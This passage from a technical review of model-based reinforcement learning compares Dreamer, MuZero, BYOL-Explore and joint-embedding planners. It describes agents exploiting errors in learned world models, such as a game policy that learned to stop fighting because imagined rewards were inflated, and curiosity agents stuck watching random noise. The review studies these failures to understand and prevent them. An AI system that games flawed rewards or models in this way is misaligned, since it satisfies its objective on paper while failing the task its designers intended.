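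Khassanov also reports that the gap stayed below 0.05 when the agent received a dense reward, which changes with its distance from the target. If the gap is real, this suggests that the reward network makes errors when it has almost no real rewards to learn from. However, a gap below 0.05 could also mean that the model was too pessimistic.

The preprint also proposes an early warning sign. Dreamer's model predicts each embedding before it receives the next image, then corrects the prediction afterward. The average size of this correction fell from 1.00 to 0.15 over training, about 50,000 steps ahead of the growing gap, and the two had a correlation of −0.91. However, any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated, and the corrections also shrink when a model is learning well. Khassanov equates the 50,000 steps with 25 seconds of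 warning, which would require an implausibly fast 2,000 steps per second.

Three proposed remedies together would reduce the gap about 14-fold, but that figure is "model-predicted", not measured. Khassanov, an independent researcher, posted the work on Zenodo, a public research repository. This single report is a good reason to look for exploitation in DreamerV3, but it can't establish how large the effect is, partly because its units are unresolved.

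### The same actions in imagination and in the simulator

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Biased Dreams*. They trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, such as running and hopping, with five training runs each. The agents used two versions of Dreamer's world model. One had the kind of embedding that DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use, but neither had the other changes those agents introduced. From 1,000 random starting states per run, they let the trained policy act for 50 imagined steps, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and subtracted the real reward from the predicted one at every step.

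Predicted rewards were accurate when the model received a real observation before each prediction. Without observations, as in Dreamer's training, they were systematically too high. The predicted body positions also drifted from the real ones, apparently toward situations common in the training data. A trained agent spends much of its time doing well, so those situations tend to have high rewards. For example, a rollout that begins with a stumbling robot might drift into normal walking, although the same actions would actually make the robot fall.

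These tasks had dense rewards, so the result conflicts with Khassanov's suggestion that dense rewards remove the problem. The result shows overestimation but doesn't clearly prove exploitation, because drift toward familiar situations could inflate the predictions for any policy, even one never trained inside the model. Repeating the measurement with such a policy would show how much of the excess comes from training against the model. The rollouts were also about three times as long as DreamerV3's.

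A common warning signal failed to detect the drift. Researchers often train several networks to make the same prediction and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the model is in an unfamiliar situation. Berger and colleagues trained five such networks. In rollouts from unusual states, disagreement started high but soon fell to its ordinary level, while the errors in body position kept growing. Once the imagined robot was in a familiar situation, all five networks agreed about what would happen next, even though the real robot was not in that situation.

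Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is that Dreamer's type of model learns its embeddings by reconstructing images from partly random codes. LeWorldModel doesn't do this, so it may not drift in the same way. It would need the same test before anyone could rely on disagreement between networks to catch errors in its forecasts.

### Dreams of 1,400 steps

Agents like Dreamer usually imagine only 15 to 20 steps at a time because errors accumulate. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, instead trained a policy in imagined games of 1,400 steps. The game has two teams of five heroes, each trying to destroy the other's defensive towers and finally its base. A match involves 206 units in all and lasts up to 6,000 steps. One policy controlled all five heroes on a team, and the opponent was a trained network supplied with the game.

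Kieto's world model predicts explicit quantities such as every unit's position and health, whereas DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel use latent models. Hand-written rules supply some events, such as the arrival of new units. The policy learned only from imagined games. Real games were used to retrain the world model and to choose between versions of the policy.

The table gives the share of real games that each version won as the side called radiant:

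| Training | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Imagined games with the game's own reward and short episodes | 0.0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More computers training in parallel | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, extra rewards for progress | 33.7% |
| World model continually retrained on the policy's new games | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, and an anchor policy | 70.2% |

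Each row includes the changes above it, but the rows are separate experiments of different lengths, so the differences between them only roughly estimate each change's contribution. The last result comes from 600 games not used to choose the policy, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 73.7%. Testing on separate games mattered because the best-looking policy before the continual retraining won 45% of the games used for selection but only 34% of new ones.

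Kieto's policy does not play better than its opponent, the supplied network. When that network plays against itself, the radiant side always wins, in less than half the time that Kieto's policy needs. Neither the network nor the policy wins from the other side. The 70.2% result is evidence that a policy can learn a useful strategy from very long imagined games, but only against one opponent and from the easier side.

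### How the policy learned to stop fighting

Before Kieto added the anchor, training repeatedly destroyed good policies. In two runs, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. These collapses led to nine restarts across the two runs. One run's learning rate was six times the other's, but the lower rate didn't delay the collapse.

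During the collapses in the slower run, Kieto correlated real wins with measurements from inside and outside the imagined games:

| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience points | 0.29 |
| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Imagined towers destroyed | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

Results improved steadily in the imagined games. In the real games, the heroes stopped fighting, so kills and deaths both fell and matches ran to the time limit.

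Kieto's explanation combines two parts of the reward. Heroes earn experience points, which make them stronger, and the world model predicted too many points for safe play away from the enemy. The policy also lost reward whenever a hero died. As an invented example, suppose a minute of fighting is truly worth 3 points, after subtracting the expected penalty for deaths, and a minute of safe play is worth 2. If the model predicts 4 for safe play, the policy learns to avoid fights. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as this kind of reversed preference between two policies.

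An error like this is so harmful because it is consistent. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a basic method of training policies, random reward errors that average zero don't push the policy in any direction. They make learning noisier, but more rollouts reduce the noise. A consistent error that depends on what the policy does pushes the policy the same way in every rollout, so more imagined games don't help.

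The death penalty is a different kind of fault because Kieto chose it. It might discourage fighting even in a perfect model, and avoiding fights would then be ordinary specification gaming. Calculating the same reward in real games before and after a collapse could separate the two causes. If the collapsed policy also earned more reward in real games, the reward was badly chosen. If it earned more only in imagination, the policy was exploiting the model.

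In an experiment with one run per condition, removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates but didn't prevent it, so the penalty can't be the whole cause. Removing a bonus for random behavior changed nothing. Only tying the policy to an earlier version of itself prevented the collapse.

### What fresh data and the anchor repaired

That earlier version is the anchor, the policy with the best record in real games so far. Training minimizes

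loss = (usual training loss) + 0.3 · KL(π(anchor) ‖ π)

where the KL term is zero if the current policy π gives every action the same probability as the anchor does, and grows as they diverge. The policy can still improve, but a large change in behavior has to earn enough imagined reward to outweigh the penalty. A new policy replaces the anchor only if it wins at least nine more games out of 300 on fresh random seeds. With the anchor in place and the death penalty gone, the run never needed a restart, and the anchor moved four times in 69 updates as real wins rose from 53% to 70%.

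The anchor limits how far the policy can follow an error, but doesn't remove the error itself. For that, Kieto continually retrained the world model, with a quarter of each training batch coming from the policy's hundred most recent real games. Kieto compared the versions on new games played by the final policy:

| World model | Towers predicted to fall, relative to real falls | Error in hero position after 200 steps |
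|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.79 | 22.8 cells |
| After continual retraining | 1.16 | 9.7 cells |

The older model had predicted the right number of falling towers in the games it trained on, but in situations the new policy created, it erred in the policy's favor, since destroying towers earns reward. After 200 steps, its health predictions were worse than assuming that nobody's health had changed. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same pattern in robot policies trained inside video models, where a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits.

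To measure how much the better model helped, Kieto froze both versions and trained the same starting policy twice in each. After 40 updates, policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of real games, and those trained in the new one won 58.2%. The difference of 9.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of 3.5 to 14.7. This is the strongest comparison in the study because only the world model differed.

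Even after retraining, the model predicted only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly disable a hero) and 42% as many hero deaths as actually occurred. In real games, the final policy set up 7% of its kills with a stun, compared with 26% for its opponent, and lost 3.3 heroes for every kill. Kieto infers that a policy can't learn the value of something its model leaves out. However, the policy already played in much the same way before the continual retraining began, which complicates this explanation.

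These repairs also took a lot of real play. The project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between policies. DreamerV3 gets fresh data as a normal part of training, but its successor, Dreamer 4, trains a *Minecraft* policy inside a video model learned largely from recorded play. That leaves fewer chances to correct the policy's mistakes with real results.

### Searching the model at decision time

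Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign of exploitation when an agent searched Dreamer's model at each decision. Their agent takes five action sequences based on suggestions from Dreamer's policy, adjusts each one slightly to increase its predicted return over 15 steps, carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted returns were close to the real ones across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They attribute this to the short horizon and constant replanning.

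The result covers one task, on which the agent averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000. Dream-MPC also searches very little, using the world model 75 times per decision, while LeWorldModel on Push-T makes up to 45,000 predictions (9,000 plans of five steps each). It also stays close to what a trained policy would do. A small gap here is therefore weak evidence about CEM, which makes hundreds of times as many predictions and has no policy to keep it near familiar behavior.

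Short forecasts can also go wrong. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a planner with a Dreamer-type world model in a driving simulator. They trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the model's embeddings and scored it by how often it ranked a scene with an obstacle above one without. The score was 0.85 for embeddings based on real observations and fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps (guessing would score 0.5). The result comes from a single training run, but it shows how a planner could steer toward an obstacle that has faded from its forecast, even without having learned any bad behavior in training.

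TD-MPC2, another reinforcement learning agent, predicts future embeddings without reconstructing images and searches at every decision, as a joint-embedding planner does, but it scores plans with a learned reward and value function, which Dreamer also uses. Its search makes 9,216 predictions per decision and looks only three steps ahead. On eight movement tasks, Spieler and Behnke measured an average score of 657 with the search and 367 with the policy alone. If the search had mainly found errors in the model, it would have lowered the score.

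In theory, looking ahead should also make an agent less sensitive to mistakes in its value function. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a bound on the return lost by an agent that plans H steps ahead and then relies on a value estimate:

loss ≤ 2 · γ^H · ε / (1 − γ^H)

where ε is the largest error in the value function and γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε for an agent that looks one step ahead and about 12ε for one that looks 15 steps ahead. But the formula leaves out errors in the world model, which usually grow as the agent looks further ahead.

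Search can also create value errors during training. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces TD-MPC2's tendency to overestimate values to a mismatch in its data. The search chooses the actions that the agent carries out and stores, but the value function estimates the reward the policy network would get. The search and the policy network choose different actions, so real experience rarely corrects an overestimate of the policy's own behavior, and the errors build up.

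On a difficult dog-running task, Spieler and Behnke saw a smaller overestimate, which became an underestimate by the end of training. They conclude that the cause may be more complicated than a constant upward bias. On the same task, they found a more useful warning signal than Berger and colleagues did. In a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns to imitate its own search, episodes with more disagreement between the value networks had much lower returns, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. These episodes came from a trained agent, though, so the result is little evidence of whether disagreement would reveal a collapse like Kieto's as it happened.

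### What carries over to joint-embedding planners

The repeated collapses in Kieto's game don't carry over directly to LeWorldModel or V-JEPA 2-AC. Each collapse happened because a policy's weights changed, and the bad behavior then appeared in every game. A planner's search doesn't change its model or cost function, so finding an error in one situation doesn't make the planner more likely to act on it in another.

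However, a planner without a learned policy can still repeat a mistake, because the error stays in its model. It can also find model errors more easily than a policy can. The *Doom* policy had to cover every situation with the same 1,088 weights, while CEM can devote its whole search to the present situation and exploit an error that occurs only there.

The cause of a bad reward also changes. Timor and colleagues split the difference between a policy's real and imagined return into two parts:

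|J(real) − J(imagined)| ≤ ε(reward) / (1 − γ) + K · ε(dynamics)

Here ε(reward) and ε(dynamics) are the largest errors that the reward network and the world model make in one step. K depends on the discount and on how much the predictions and the policy change when the state changes slightly. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a reward error of 0.01 at every step can add up to 3.3.

A planner with a fixed cost formula has no counterpart to the first term, so an error like the excess experience points can't arise in the same way. It does have a close counterpart to the second term, because its forecasts can still be wrong. The bound's exact formula is of limited use even for DreamerV3, because it requires that nearby states hardly move apart over time, which is unrealistic for a robot that might either keep its balance or fall. The bound always held in tests on simple systems, but it was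 typically about 65 times too large.

Kieto's experience with fresh data is more worrying for planners that learn from fixed logs. The older world model was accurate on its training games but badly wrong on games played by the new policy. A LeWorldModel planner can create the same mismatch, and it has no retraining loop to correct it. The obvious remedy would be to add the planner's own attempts to the logs and retrain. Kieto's comparison between frozen models suggests that this could help considerably.

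A planner's designers can easily get an outside check by comparing predicted and realized costs after every plan, whereas Kieto needed thousands of real games to get one. But this comparison comes only after the robot has acted, and it doesn't catch errors in the encoder.

The distinction between training and searching weakens once designers add learned parts. A policy that imitates the planner, as in the TD-MPC2 variant, could learn an error that the search makes repeatedly, and a value function could learn a wrong estimate from it. Dream-MPC also starts each search partly from its previous plan, so an error could carry over from one decision to the next within an episode.

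A direct comparison of policy training and CEM would use the same frozen world model and goal-distance cost for both. Researchers would train a policy inside the model for increasing numbers of updates and give CEM increasing numbers of samples, measuring at each stage how far the realized cost exceeded the predicted cost. If the excess grew with policy training but stayed flat for CEM, the danger would come mainly from repeated training against the model. If it grew for both, searching afresh at every step would offer much less protection.

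## Exploration failures and gaps in logged data

An agent can fail simply because it never finds any reward, without gaming its reward or acting on a wrong forecast. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach a key, which earns the first points. DQN, an early agent that explored by sometimes acting at random, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

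Random actions are very unlikely to succeed when a task requires a long sequence of correct choices, because each additional choice multiplies the odds against success. In a hypothetical level that requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random player would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

### MuZero without rewards

Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times the human one. On *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, a treasure hunt in a jungle, Schrittwieser and colleagues report these averages:

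| Game and starting point | Random play | Human | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the beginning | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, from positions in human games | 25 | 4,182 | 57 |
| *Pitfall*, from the beginning | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| *Pitfall*, from positions in human games | −349 | 5,999 | −801 |

*Pitfall* takes points away for mistakes, so a score of 0 fits an agent that has learned to avoid penalties but hasn't found any treasure. MuZero did worse than random play from unfamiliar positions. Ape-X and R2D2, two earlier agents without a world model, scored 2,500 and 2,061 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so MuZero's world model gave it no advantage in finding rewards.

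MuZero explores mainly by choosing its real actions at random in proportion to

N(a)^(1/T)

where N(a) is the number of times the search visited action a, and T is a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25 during training. If the search visits one action 40 times and another 10 times, the agent picks the less visited one 20% of the time at first, 6% of the time later and 0.4% of the time at the end. This schedule reduces exploration whether or not the agent has found any reward.

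If every reward so far has been zero, MuZero's networks can correctly predict zero for everything they have seen. These predictions give the search no basis for choosing the ladder over the wall. The model also learns only from rewards, values and moves, so little in its training pushes it to represent the key or the enemy. A joint-embedding predictor doesn't have this problem, because it learns from every change in the image.

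*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* traces the weakness to the search, which treats a prediction backed by thousands of examples the same way as a guess. The paper's method passes an estimate of the model's uncertainty up the tree along with the values, so that the search can favor a path because its outcome is unknown. An agent using this method performed significantly better than an otherwise equivalent agent that estimated uncertainty without the search.

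### Dreamer and sparse rewards

Dreamer's record is better, though uneven. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that DreamerV2, with a lower discount factor and no exploration bonus, roughly matched an agent with an exploration bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. DreamerV3 found diamonds in *Minecraft*, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 only occasionally completes the task. In Minigrid, a set of small grid puzzles, *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) found that DreamerV3 settled on a worse policy than IMPALA, an older agent without a world model. Adding a bonus based on changes in the environment helped DreamerV3 in the survival game Crafter but hurt it in Minigrid.

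*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) gives the agent a bonus for reaching states where several world models disagree about the reward, and also replays the most informative experience more often. The agent learned faster, especially when rewards were sparse. But if the training data contains no rewards, the models may all come to predict zero, and the bonus would disappear while the agent still needs it to find a reward.

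Sparse rewards can cause the opposite problem too, if Khassanov's report of large imagined rewards in AntMaze is right.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curiosity reward encourages an agent to seek experiences that its world model predicts badly. As the model learns from those experiences, its predictions improve and the reward for them falls, so the agent has to look elsewhere.

This breaks down when something is random. A television that shows static produces a new image at every step, and no amount of training makes the next one predictable. An agent paid for prediction error can therefore watch it forever. For a model that predicts the next embedding as ẑ when the real one is z, the average squared error splits into two parts:

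average of ‖z − ẑ‖² = ‖(mean of z) − ẑ‖² + (variance of z)

Training can reduce the first part of the error to zero, but it can't change the variance. If the outcome is a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. A new corridor might begin with an error of 2 and fall to 0 once the agent has learned its layout. After that, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from watching the coin than from revisiting the corridor.

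Plan2Explore, the agent introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), avoids this by rewarding disagreement. It trains a Dreamer-type world model and several small networks that each predict what follows from a state and an action. The bonus is high where the networks' predictions differ. In the coin example, every network eventually predicts 0.5, so the disagreement falls to zero even though each is still wrong by 0.5 on every toss.

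Disagreement between the networks' predictions is also more practical for planning, because an agent can compute it for imagined futures but can measure prediction error only after acting. Plan2Explore can therefore train its exploration policy inside the world model and seek out states it expects to be new.

The method depends on the networks disagreeing where they should. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, warn that such networks often converge too early on the same outputs. Berger and colleagues saw a related problem when five networks agreed about an imagined robot that had drifted from the real one.

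Random network distillation (RND), an older method, rewards the agent when one network fails to predict another network's output for the current image. The second network's weights are random and fixed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards learning progress, so an error that never shrinks earns no reward. Its agent made some progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

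*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) added an RND novelty bonus to MuZero. MuZero's search can only use a prediction of this bonus, so a wrong prediction could lead the agent to states that aren't novel, much as a wrong reward prediction could lead it to states that aren't rewarding.

### BYOL-Explore: curiosity from a joint-embedding predictor

BYOL-Explore is the curiosity method closest to a joint-embedding planner. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, train an encoder and a predictor that forecasts the embeddings of future images, up to eight steps ahead in Atari, without reconstructing the images. A second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, provides the real embeddings for comparison. After scaling both embeddings to length 1, the error of a forecast is

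error = ‖ẑ − z‖²

The networks learn to reduce this forecast error, while the policy learns to reach images for which it is large. The reward for reaching an image is the sum of the errors in all earlier forecasts of it. LeWorldModel calculates nearly the same quantity during training but doesn't use it as a reward.

The policy itself is an ordinary model-free one, which doesn't search the world model. Guo and colleagues trained it on a mixture of the game's reward and the curiosity reward. The table gives the best average scores during training:

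| Agent | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 160 | 0 |
| With RND | 4,554 | 0 |
| With BYOL-Explore | 13,518 | 25,176 |
| With BYOL-Explore, but random embeddings as targets | 9 | −4 |

The first three rows show how much a curiosity reward can matter when the learning method is the same. The last row shows how much this reward depends on a learned embedding. Even without the game's reward, BYOL-Explore visited more than 20 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* on average. It also did well on five of eight difficult 3D tasks on which earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make significant progress.

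Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics". Jarrett and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore in random environments and found that it did not cope with the randomness. Its joint-embedding design could have helped, because the encoder can make prediction easier by leaving out whatever is unpredictable.

### How BYOL-Explore got stuck

The first test was a small maze with four markers, one behind each of four blocks. The agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and received nothing but the curiosity reward. Jarrett and colleagues compared BYOL-Explore with RND and with their own method, BYOL-Hindsight, using three random seeds:

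| Randomness in the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four | Reached all four |
| Blocks that drift at random | Got little further than two | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels over a quarter of the images | Did worse than with drifting blocks | Did worse than with drifting blocks | Explored the whole maze, slightly later |
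| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Got stuck at once | Did much worse | Explored the whole maze |

In the last condition, BYOL-Explore learned to do nothing over and over, because doing nothing switched on the noise.

This is specification gaming. Training favored the action because it kept the agent's reward high, even though the agent had stopped exploring. Better predictions wouldn't help, because the noise is unpredictable. The designers had also fixed the reward formula in advance. Like a joint-embedding planner's cost, it measured the distance between two embeddings, but BYOL-Explore tries to maximize that distance while the planner tries to minimize it.

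The encoder kept enough of the noise for the agent to exploit. LeWorldModel's encoder is trained differently and might discard more of it, but the loss term that prevents collapse also rewards variation in the embeddings, which the encoder can easily get from noise.

The traps can also occur naturally. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, banks reappear in random places and bombs go off at unpredictable moments. BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, even when it also received the game's reward. BYOL-Hindsight did far better. With both curiosity and the game's reward, it was earning almost 20,000 points after 1.2 million training steps, compared with 2,000 for curiosity alone, but the curiosity-only version later overtook it. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the game's reward encouraged the agent to stay in each city collecting points, while curiosity kept it moving to new ones.

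*Curiosity in Hindsight* compares BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight on *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action 10% of the time. With curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately. BYOL-Hindsight found about 25% fewer rooms than in the ordinary game, and its score fell by about 75% because sticky actions also make it harder to stay alive. Without sticky actions, the two methods did about equally well. BYOL-Hindsight also did better on most of the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, again with sticky actions, but this test used only one seed.

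BYOL-Hindsight trains a network to summarize what was unpredictable about each outcome, and gives the model that summary after the fact. For example, nobody can predict a die roll, but learning that the die showed a three fully explains why a bet on six lost. The method penalizes the network for including anything the state and action already reveal. The agent earns a reward only for the error that remains once the model has the summary.

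Jarrett and colleagues point out that the noisy-television problem can occur even in a deterministic world. If a model is too small to learn some part of its environment, its prediction errors on that part never go away, and an agent rewarded for those errors can get stuck there. This matters for compact models such as LeWorldModel. Errors spread evenly across the environment do less harm, because no one place gives more reward than the rest.

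### From exploration to coverage

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC can't get stuck like this or fail to find a reward, because they learn from fixed logs and the user supplies the goal. Their logs can have gaps, though. If the logs never show a robot opening a drawer, the planner can still evaluate pulling the handle, but the world model has to predict the result without any examples of it.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much gaps in logged data matter in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They built 23 datasets of varying size and quality and used them to compare PLDM, a joint-embedding planner, with five methods that learn policies from the same data. PLDM scores a plan by summing the distance to the goal's embedding at every step, not just the last, and in most experiments it replans after each action.

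Most of the tests used two rooms separated by a wall with one door. The agent started in one room and had 200 steps to reach a point in the other. In the standard data, about 35% of the recorded paths went through the door. In a second dataset of the same size, none did:

| Method | Success with door crossings in the data | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
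| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |

The planner's success rate fell by more than half, although it held up better than the four methods at the bottom of the table. Those four train a policy to reach states that appear later in the same recorded path, so if no path crosses the door, the policy gets no training in reaching the other room.

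HILP also learns a policy, but it first learns an embedding in which distance is proportional to the number of steps between two states. Its perfect score shows that the data contained enough information to solve the task, so the missing crossings can't fully explain PLDM's failures. PLDM's model may have mispredicted what happens at the door, or its distance measure may have ranked positions on either side of the wall badly. A poor distance measure could also have contributed to its failures with the standard data. Running PLDM's search with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model would distinguish between these explanations.

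### Where the planner did better

Other gaps in the data favored the planner:

- With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded almost 50% of the time, ahead of all the other methods.
- When the recorded paths were only 16 steps long, PLDM and HILP could still solve tasks that needed about 90 steps, while the goal-reaching policies failed.
- When the data came from an agent moving completely at random, PLDM and HILP again did better than the rest.
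- In mazes with new layouts, PLDM succeeded after training on as few as five layouts, and the other methods failed. All of them could solve a single fixed maze.

A planner can therefore work without examples of good behavior as long as the data shows what actions do. The random agent stayed within about 10 units of its starting point in a space 64 units wide, so it rarely reached anywhere useful. But it started from random places, and together its short walks covered the rooms. Removing the door crossings did more damage because it took away every example of one important kind of movement. A large log of skilled demonstrations could have the same weakness if it contains no mistakes, since the model would have no examples of what mistakes lead to.

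These were simple, deterministic navigation tasks, and Sobal and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to physical robots. A robot hand can go wrong in many more ways than a dot in a room, so it would be much harder to cover the effects of its actions with random movement. The planner was also about 100 times slower than the policies, taking 13.4 seconds per episode versus 0.12 for GCIQL.

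### Planners that collect their own data

The old exploration failures could return if a planner chose its own experience. Suppose a PLDM-style planner starts with no data on door crossings and retrains on its own attempts. If its model wrongly predicts that the doorway is solid, the planner will never plan a route through the doorway, and the new data will never correct the mistake. The reverse error, predicting a way through a solid wall, is much easier to fix because the agent will hit the wall and the collision will become training data.

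This is still an easier problem than MuZero's in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A goal image defines every state's distance from the goal, so the planner always has a direction to follow, although it may lead to a dead end. Varied goals would also help, since a planner given many goals will try more actions than one given a single goal.

Researchers are already combining these parts. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) describes a goal-reaching agent that uses Plan2Explore's bonus to gather data and chooses practice goals that should lead to unfamiliar states. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) combines Plan2Explore with DreamerV3, and one version learns by predicting the next embedding instead of reconstructing images. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a world model's curiosity signal helps a robot choose what to look at so that its vision improves. LeCun's 2022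 proposal also allows curiosity to be one of an agent's built-in costs.

A designer could add curiosity to a planner by subtracting a bonus from its cost:

C = ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖² − β · U

where U measures how unfamiliar the plan's outcome is and β sets how much that counts. Here is an invented example with β = 1:

| Plan | Distance term | Bonus U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move toward the goal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
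| Watch a flickering screen | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The planner watches the screen. If U measures disagreement among several networks that keep learning from what the agent sees, U eventually drops below 8 and the planner goes to the goal. If U estimates prediction error, it stays high and the planner never leaves the screen. With frozen weights, which LeWorldModel currently has, even disagreement would never fall, so any unfamiliar object could keep the planner from the goal, as a noisy television does.

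The bonus also removes a safeguard of scoring plans by distance alone, which is that no plan can score better than a perfect match with the goal image. With the bonus, a plan can score higher by leading to states missing from the model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable.

You et al. suggested the opposite for a planner performing its task, a penalty on plans that stray from the data. This makes β negative in the formula above. A planner that collects its own data would need a positive β while exploring and a negative one while performing its task, and someone would have to decide when to switch.

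## Direct tests of planners with a fixed latent cost

Researchers have also tested joint-embedding planners directly. In a simulator, they can run both the plan the agent chose and plans it rejected, which helps them locate the part that failed. Zeng and colleagues examined three failed runs of LeWorldModel on Cube, a task in which a robot arm must move a cube to within 4 centimeters of its target.

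### Three replayed failures

For two of the runs, Zeng and colleagues restored the simulator to the moment of the bad decision and executed a different plan from the same pool of CEM candidates. The second run is the possible case of model exploitation described earlier.

| Run | Plan | Predicted cost | Realized cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chosen | Not reported | 207.37 | Cube 10.00 cm from target |
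| First | Alternative | Not reported | 345.24 | Cube 1.49 cm from target, success |
| Second | Chosen | 2.87 | 227.16 | Failure |
| Second | Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | Success |

In the first run, the worse outcome has the lower realized cost. The realized costs come from camera images of the real outcomes, so a better world model would not change them. The error comes from the encoder and the distance formula together, and it resembles a misspecified reward.

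Zeng and colleagues also measured the distance to the goal in the complete physical state, which includes the arm as well as the cube. It was 0.473 for the alternative plan and 2.026 for the chosen one. A misplaced arm therefore doesn't explain why the image of the better outcome was further from the goal image in the embedding space. Without the predicted costs, though, it isn't clear that this encoder error caused the planner's choice.

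In the second run, the realized costs rank the outcomes correctly, but the predicted costs rank them in reverse. The encoder distinguished the good outcome from the bad one once it had happened, but the world model predicted the wrong outcomes. This resembles model exploitation, and a more accurate world model would fix it.

The third run failed after Zeng and colleagues changed only the appearance of the images, leaving the robot, cube and target in the same positions. When the researchers restored the original appearance for only the first planning decision, the agent completed the task after 21 of its 50 steps.

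Zeng and colleagues picked all three runs from the failures of one trained model, so the runs show what can go wrong but not how often. CEM acts on a distribution fitted to its best plans rather than on the single best candidate, so the replays prove that the pool contained a better plan but not that a correct ranking would have led the planner to it.

To find out how common such errors are, Zeng and colleagues ran thousands of comparisons on Cube. They did the same for PhyLatent, their modified version of LeWorldModel:

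| Error | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|
| A change of appearance reverses a comparison that was correct | 19.58% | 10.99% |
| A physically distant state is at least as close in the embedding space as a nearby one | 45.51% | 32.82% |
| Forecasts fail to separate two outcomes more widely than two similar ones, though the real images do | 14.47% | 7.65% |

LeWorldModel's distances were barely better than chance on the comparisons in the second row, where random guessing would give about 50%. Yet it completed 69.67% of Cube trials. The second-row comparisons use images from across the dataset, while a planner only has to compare outcomes it can reach from one starting point.

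PhyLatent completed 81.67% of Cube trials and averaged 86.54% over four tasks, against 79.92% for LeWorldModel. Lower error rates did not always bring more success. Removing one of PhyLatent's training terms cut the second error rate further, to 28.85%, but success fell to 79.33%.

### Success rates in simulation and on real robots

Despite these errors, LeWorldModel completes most trials of the four tasks on which researchers usually test it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, and Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, both ran it as a baseline for their own methods. The figures for random actions come from Zhang and colleagues:

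| Task | Random actions | Maes and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bai and Xiong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 5.3% | 96% | 84.5% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| Reacher | 12.0% | 86% | 82.3% | 85.3% | 96.0% |
| Two-room navigation | 2.0% | 87% | 83.2% | 90.7% | 97.4% |
| Cube | 42.0% | 74% | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |

Random actions succeed in 42% of Cube trials, so the Cube figures are less impressive than they look. In many trials the cube hardly has to move. Zeng and colleagues sorted the trials by how far the cube had to move, and in the quarter with the longest moves LeWorldModel succeeded 26.67% of the time, against 60.00% for PhyLatent. When there were two cubes to place, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 36.0% for LeWorldModel and 32.7% for random actions.

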